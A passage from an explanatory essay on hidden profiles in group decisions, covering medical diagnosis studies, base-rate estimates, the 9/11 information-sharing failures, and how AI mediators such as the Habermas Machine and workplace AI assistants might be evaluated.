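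Teams mentioned shared information more often than unshared information (p < .0001), and they misdiagnosed cases more often when the unshared information was crucial (p < .01). Members had seen different tapes in the other cases too, so the additional errors came from dividing the facts that the diagnosis depended on. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) reports that experience did not significantly affect accuracy, but 24 teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

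In a 1998 study of 48 interns and 24 third-year students, Larson and colleagues linked accurate diagnoses to pooling unshared information. As in Winquist and Larson's experiment, pooling more shared information did not help.

The medical evidence is limited, and two of the three studies may describe the same teams. The 1996 study by Larson and colleagues, like the paper from 2000, used two cases and had 24 residents, 24 interns and 24 students. In all three studies, a third of the participants were still students and the patients were not real. Radcliffe and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how medical experts combine their judgements, including these three, and none of the 15 traced the effects on patients.

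When doctors all have the same evidence, they may not need a discussion. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined the diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made independently for the same online cases. The combined lists were more accurate than individual doctors' diagnoses, even with only two people, and accuracy increased with group size, up to nine people. Like a confidence-weighted vote, a combined list would fail on a strong hidden profile, so before choosing a tool, a hospital needs to know whether its doctors have different information.

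### How often do real decisions hide the best option?

Laboratory experiments can't show how often real groups face hidden profiles, because the experimenter builds the hidden profile into the task. As a starting point, suppose the three judges from the first example again have six shared facts and four unshared facts each, but a coin toss decides which candidate each fact favours. All three judges will start out preferring the candidate who is worse on the pooled facts in only 0.35% of decisions, or about one in 280. At least two of the three will do so in about 2.5% of decisions.

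In real groups, however, information isn't distributed at random. Suppose three managers are choosing between two software packages. The six shared facts come from one supplier's brochure, and all favour that supplier's product. The twelve unshared facts come from the managers' separate enquiries, and each has a 75% chance of favouring the rival. All three managers will start out preferring the advertised product, but 39% of the time the pooled facts will favour the rival.

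Hidden profiles should therefore be most common in groups where everyone has read the same one-sided summary but different members know about different problems. They are also likely in specialist panels. Bang and Frith give the example of a grant panel where every member can judge an applicant's track record but only one or two can judge the risk of a new method, so the panel may concentrate on the track record.

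Groups often do well on other problems, so the low solution rates in hidden profile experiments are not a general measure of how well groups think. Bang and Frith report that only 10–20% of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with about 70% of groups.

Even a rare problem may be worth addressing if the mistakes are serious. Suppose 1% of a hospital's case conferences are hidden profiles, and a mediator raises the share of those that reach the right decision from 30% to 45%. In 1,000 conferences, it would prevent 1.5 wrong decisions. If each conference has three doctors and the mediator adds five minutes, it would take up 250 hours of doctors' time, or about 167 hours for each mistake prevented. That could be justified if the mistake is a missed cancer, but not if it is a minor one.

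The benefit would also be cancelled if the mediator lowered accuracy in the other 990 conferences by just 0.15 percentage points. An experiment with 112 ordinary groups per condition can only rule out falls of about ten points or more. A hospital in this position would therefore need far more evidence of safety, or a way to use the mediator only when a hidden profile is likely.

### Cases chosen after a failure

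People often illustrate hidden profiles with the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the US government's 9/11 Commission, the CIA knew by March 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have them put on a watchlist until August 2001. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned about suspicious students at flight schools, and in August FBI agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, another suspicious flight student. The Commission's 2004 report concluded that agencies had failed to share information or pool their analysis.

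The example shows that dividing information can have terrible consequences, but the agencies faced a different problem from a small group choosing from a list of options. Their clues lay among huge numbers of irrelevant reports, and some officials misunderstood what the law allowed them to share. A mediator that could get three people in a chat to compare fact sheets might not have helped the agencies.

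We also can't tell from the attacks how often unshared information causes disasters. Investigators looked for missed clues because they knew what had happened. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how often agencies failed to share information and nothing went wrong, and how often agencies shared it and still missed a plot.

A large sample of failures has the same limitation. *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (2007) reports handoff problems in 20% of errors that involved trainees and 12% of errors that did not. If handoff problems were also present in 20% of trainees' cases that went well, a hospital could not use them to predict which cases were likely to go wrong. If they were present in only 2%, they would be a serious warning sign. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a sample that includes successful cases.

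### Disputes over values

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Two members of a town council may agree that a housing plan would provide 40 homes and destroy a park, and still vote differently because one cares more about housing and the other about green space. A hidden profile task would count one of them as wrong because its scoring rule fixes how much each fact matters.

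*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator for disputes of this kind. Members of a small group first write their opinions on a political question in private. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses these predictions to choose a statement. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

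Participants in Britain preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together after they used the system, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. The revised statements took account of criticisms from the minority.

These are reasonable outcomes for a value dispute, but they would be poor evidence of success on a hidden profile. If the three judges used the Habermas Machine, all three opinions would favour the decoy, and the system would search for a statement that people with those opinions would support. The judges' written reasons might contain some unshared facts, but the voting rule would not reward a draft for using them to challenge the group's choice. A mediator that is very good at drawing out facts, on the other hand, may not help the divided council.

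Evaluating an AI that mediates disagreements about values requires other measures. Researchers can ask whether each side thinks the statement represents its views fairly, whether the minority accepts the statement, and whether people still endorse it weeks later. They should also check whether the AI pushes groups in a particular direction, as Parisi and colleagues' facilitators may have done with charity donations.

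AI tools for public deliberation have since been used outside the laboratory. In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about the area's future and let them vote on one another's suggestions. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort and summarise the results. The organisers could count participants and identify ideas with broad support, but participation and support do not establish whether a town has made a better decision.

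Many real disputes involve both facts and values. The council members may disagree about parks and also not realize that one of them knows the site floods. A mediator could ask what each person knows about the site before asking what matters most to them. A hidden profile task can test how well the mediator does the first step.

### Trials in workplaces

Large workplace trials of AI in 2025 did not measure how well groups made decisions. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave randomly chosen employees at dozens of companies an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meeting software. Regular users spent less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers studied how people spend their time, so the results can't show whether meetings led to better decisions.

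*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of divided knowledge. 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without an AI assistant. Individuals with AI produced ideas of about the same quality as pairs without it. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared.

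The AI may therefore have supplied knowledge that a colleague would otherwise have brought. This kind of content intervention works best for widely available knowledge. A general-purpose assistant can explain how marketing works, but it has no access to what one customer told a colleague last week. The researchers measured the quality of the ideas, the time people took and how they felt, but had no record of which facts each person knew beforehand.

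A field trial could create such a record with real patients, colleagues and consequences, and without inventing any facts. Before a case conference, each doctor would privately write down the findings they considered important. The hospital would randomly assign some conferences an AI mediator, which would not see the notes. Researchers could compare the notes with a transcript to see which unshared findings came up, and later check the team's diagnosis against test results. Some diagnoses would never be certain. Writing the notes might itself make doctors more likely to speak up, but they would write them whether or not their conference had a mediator.
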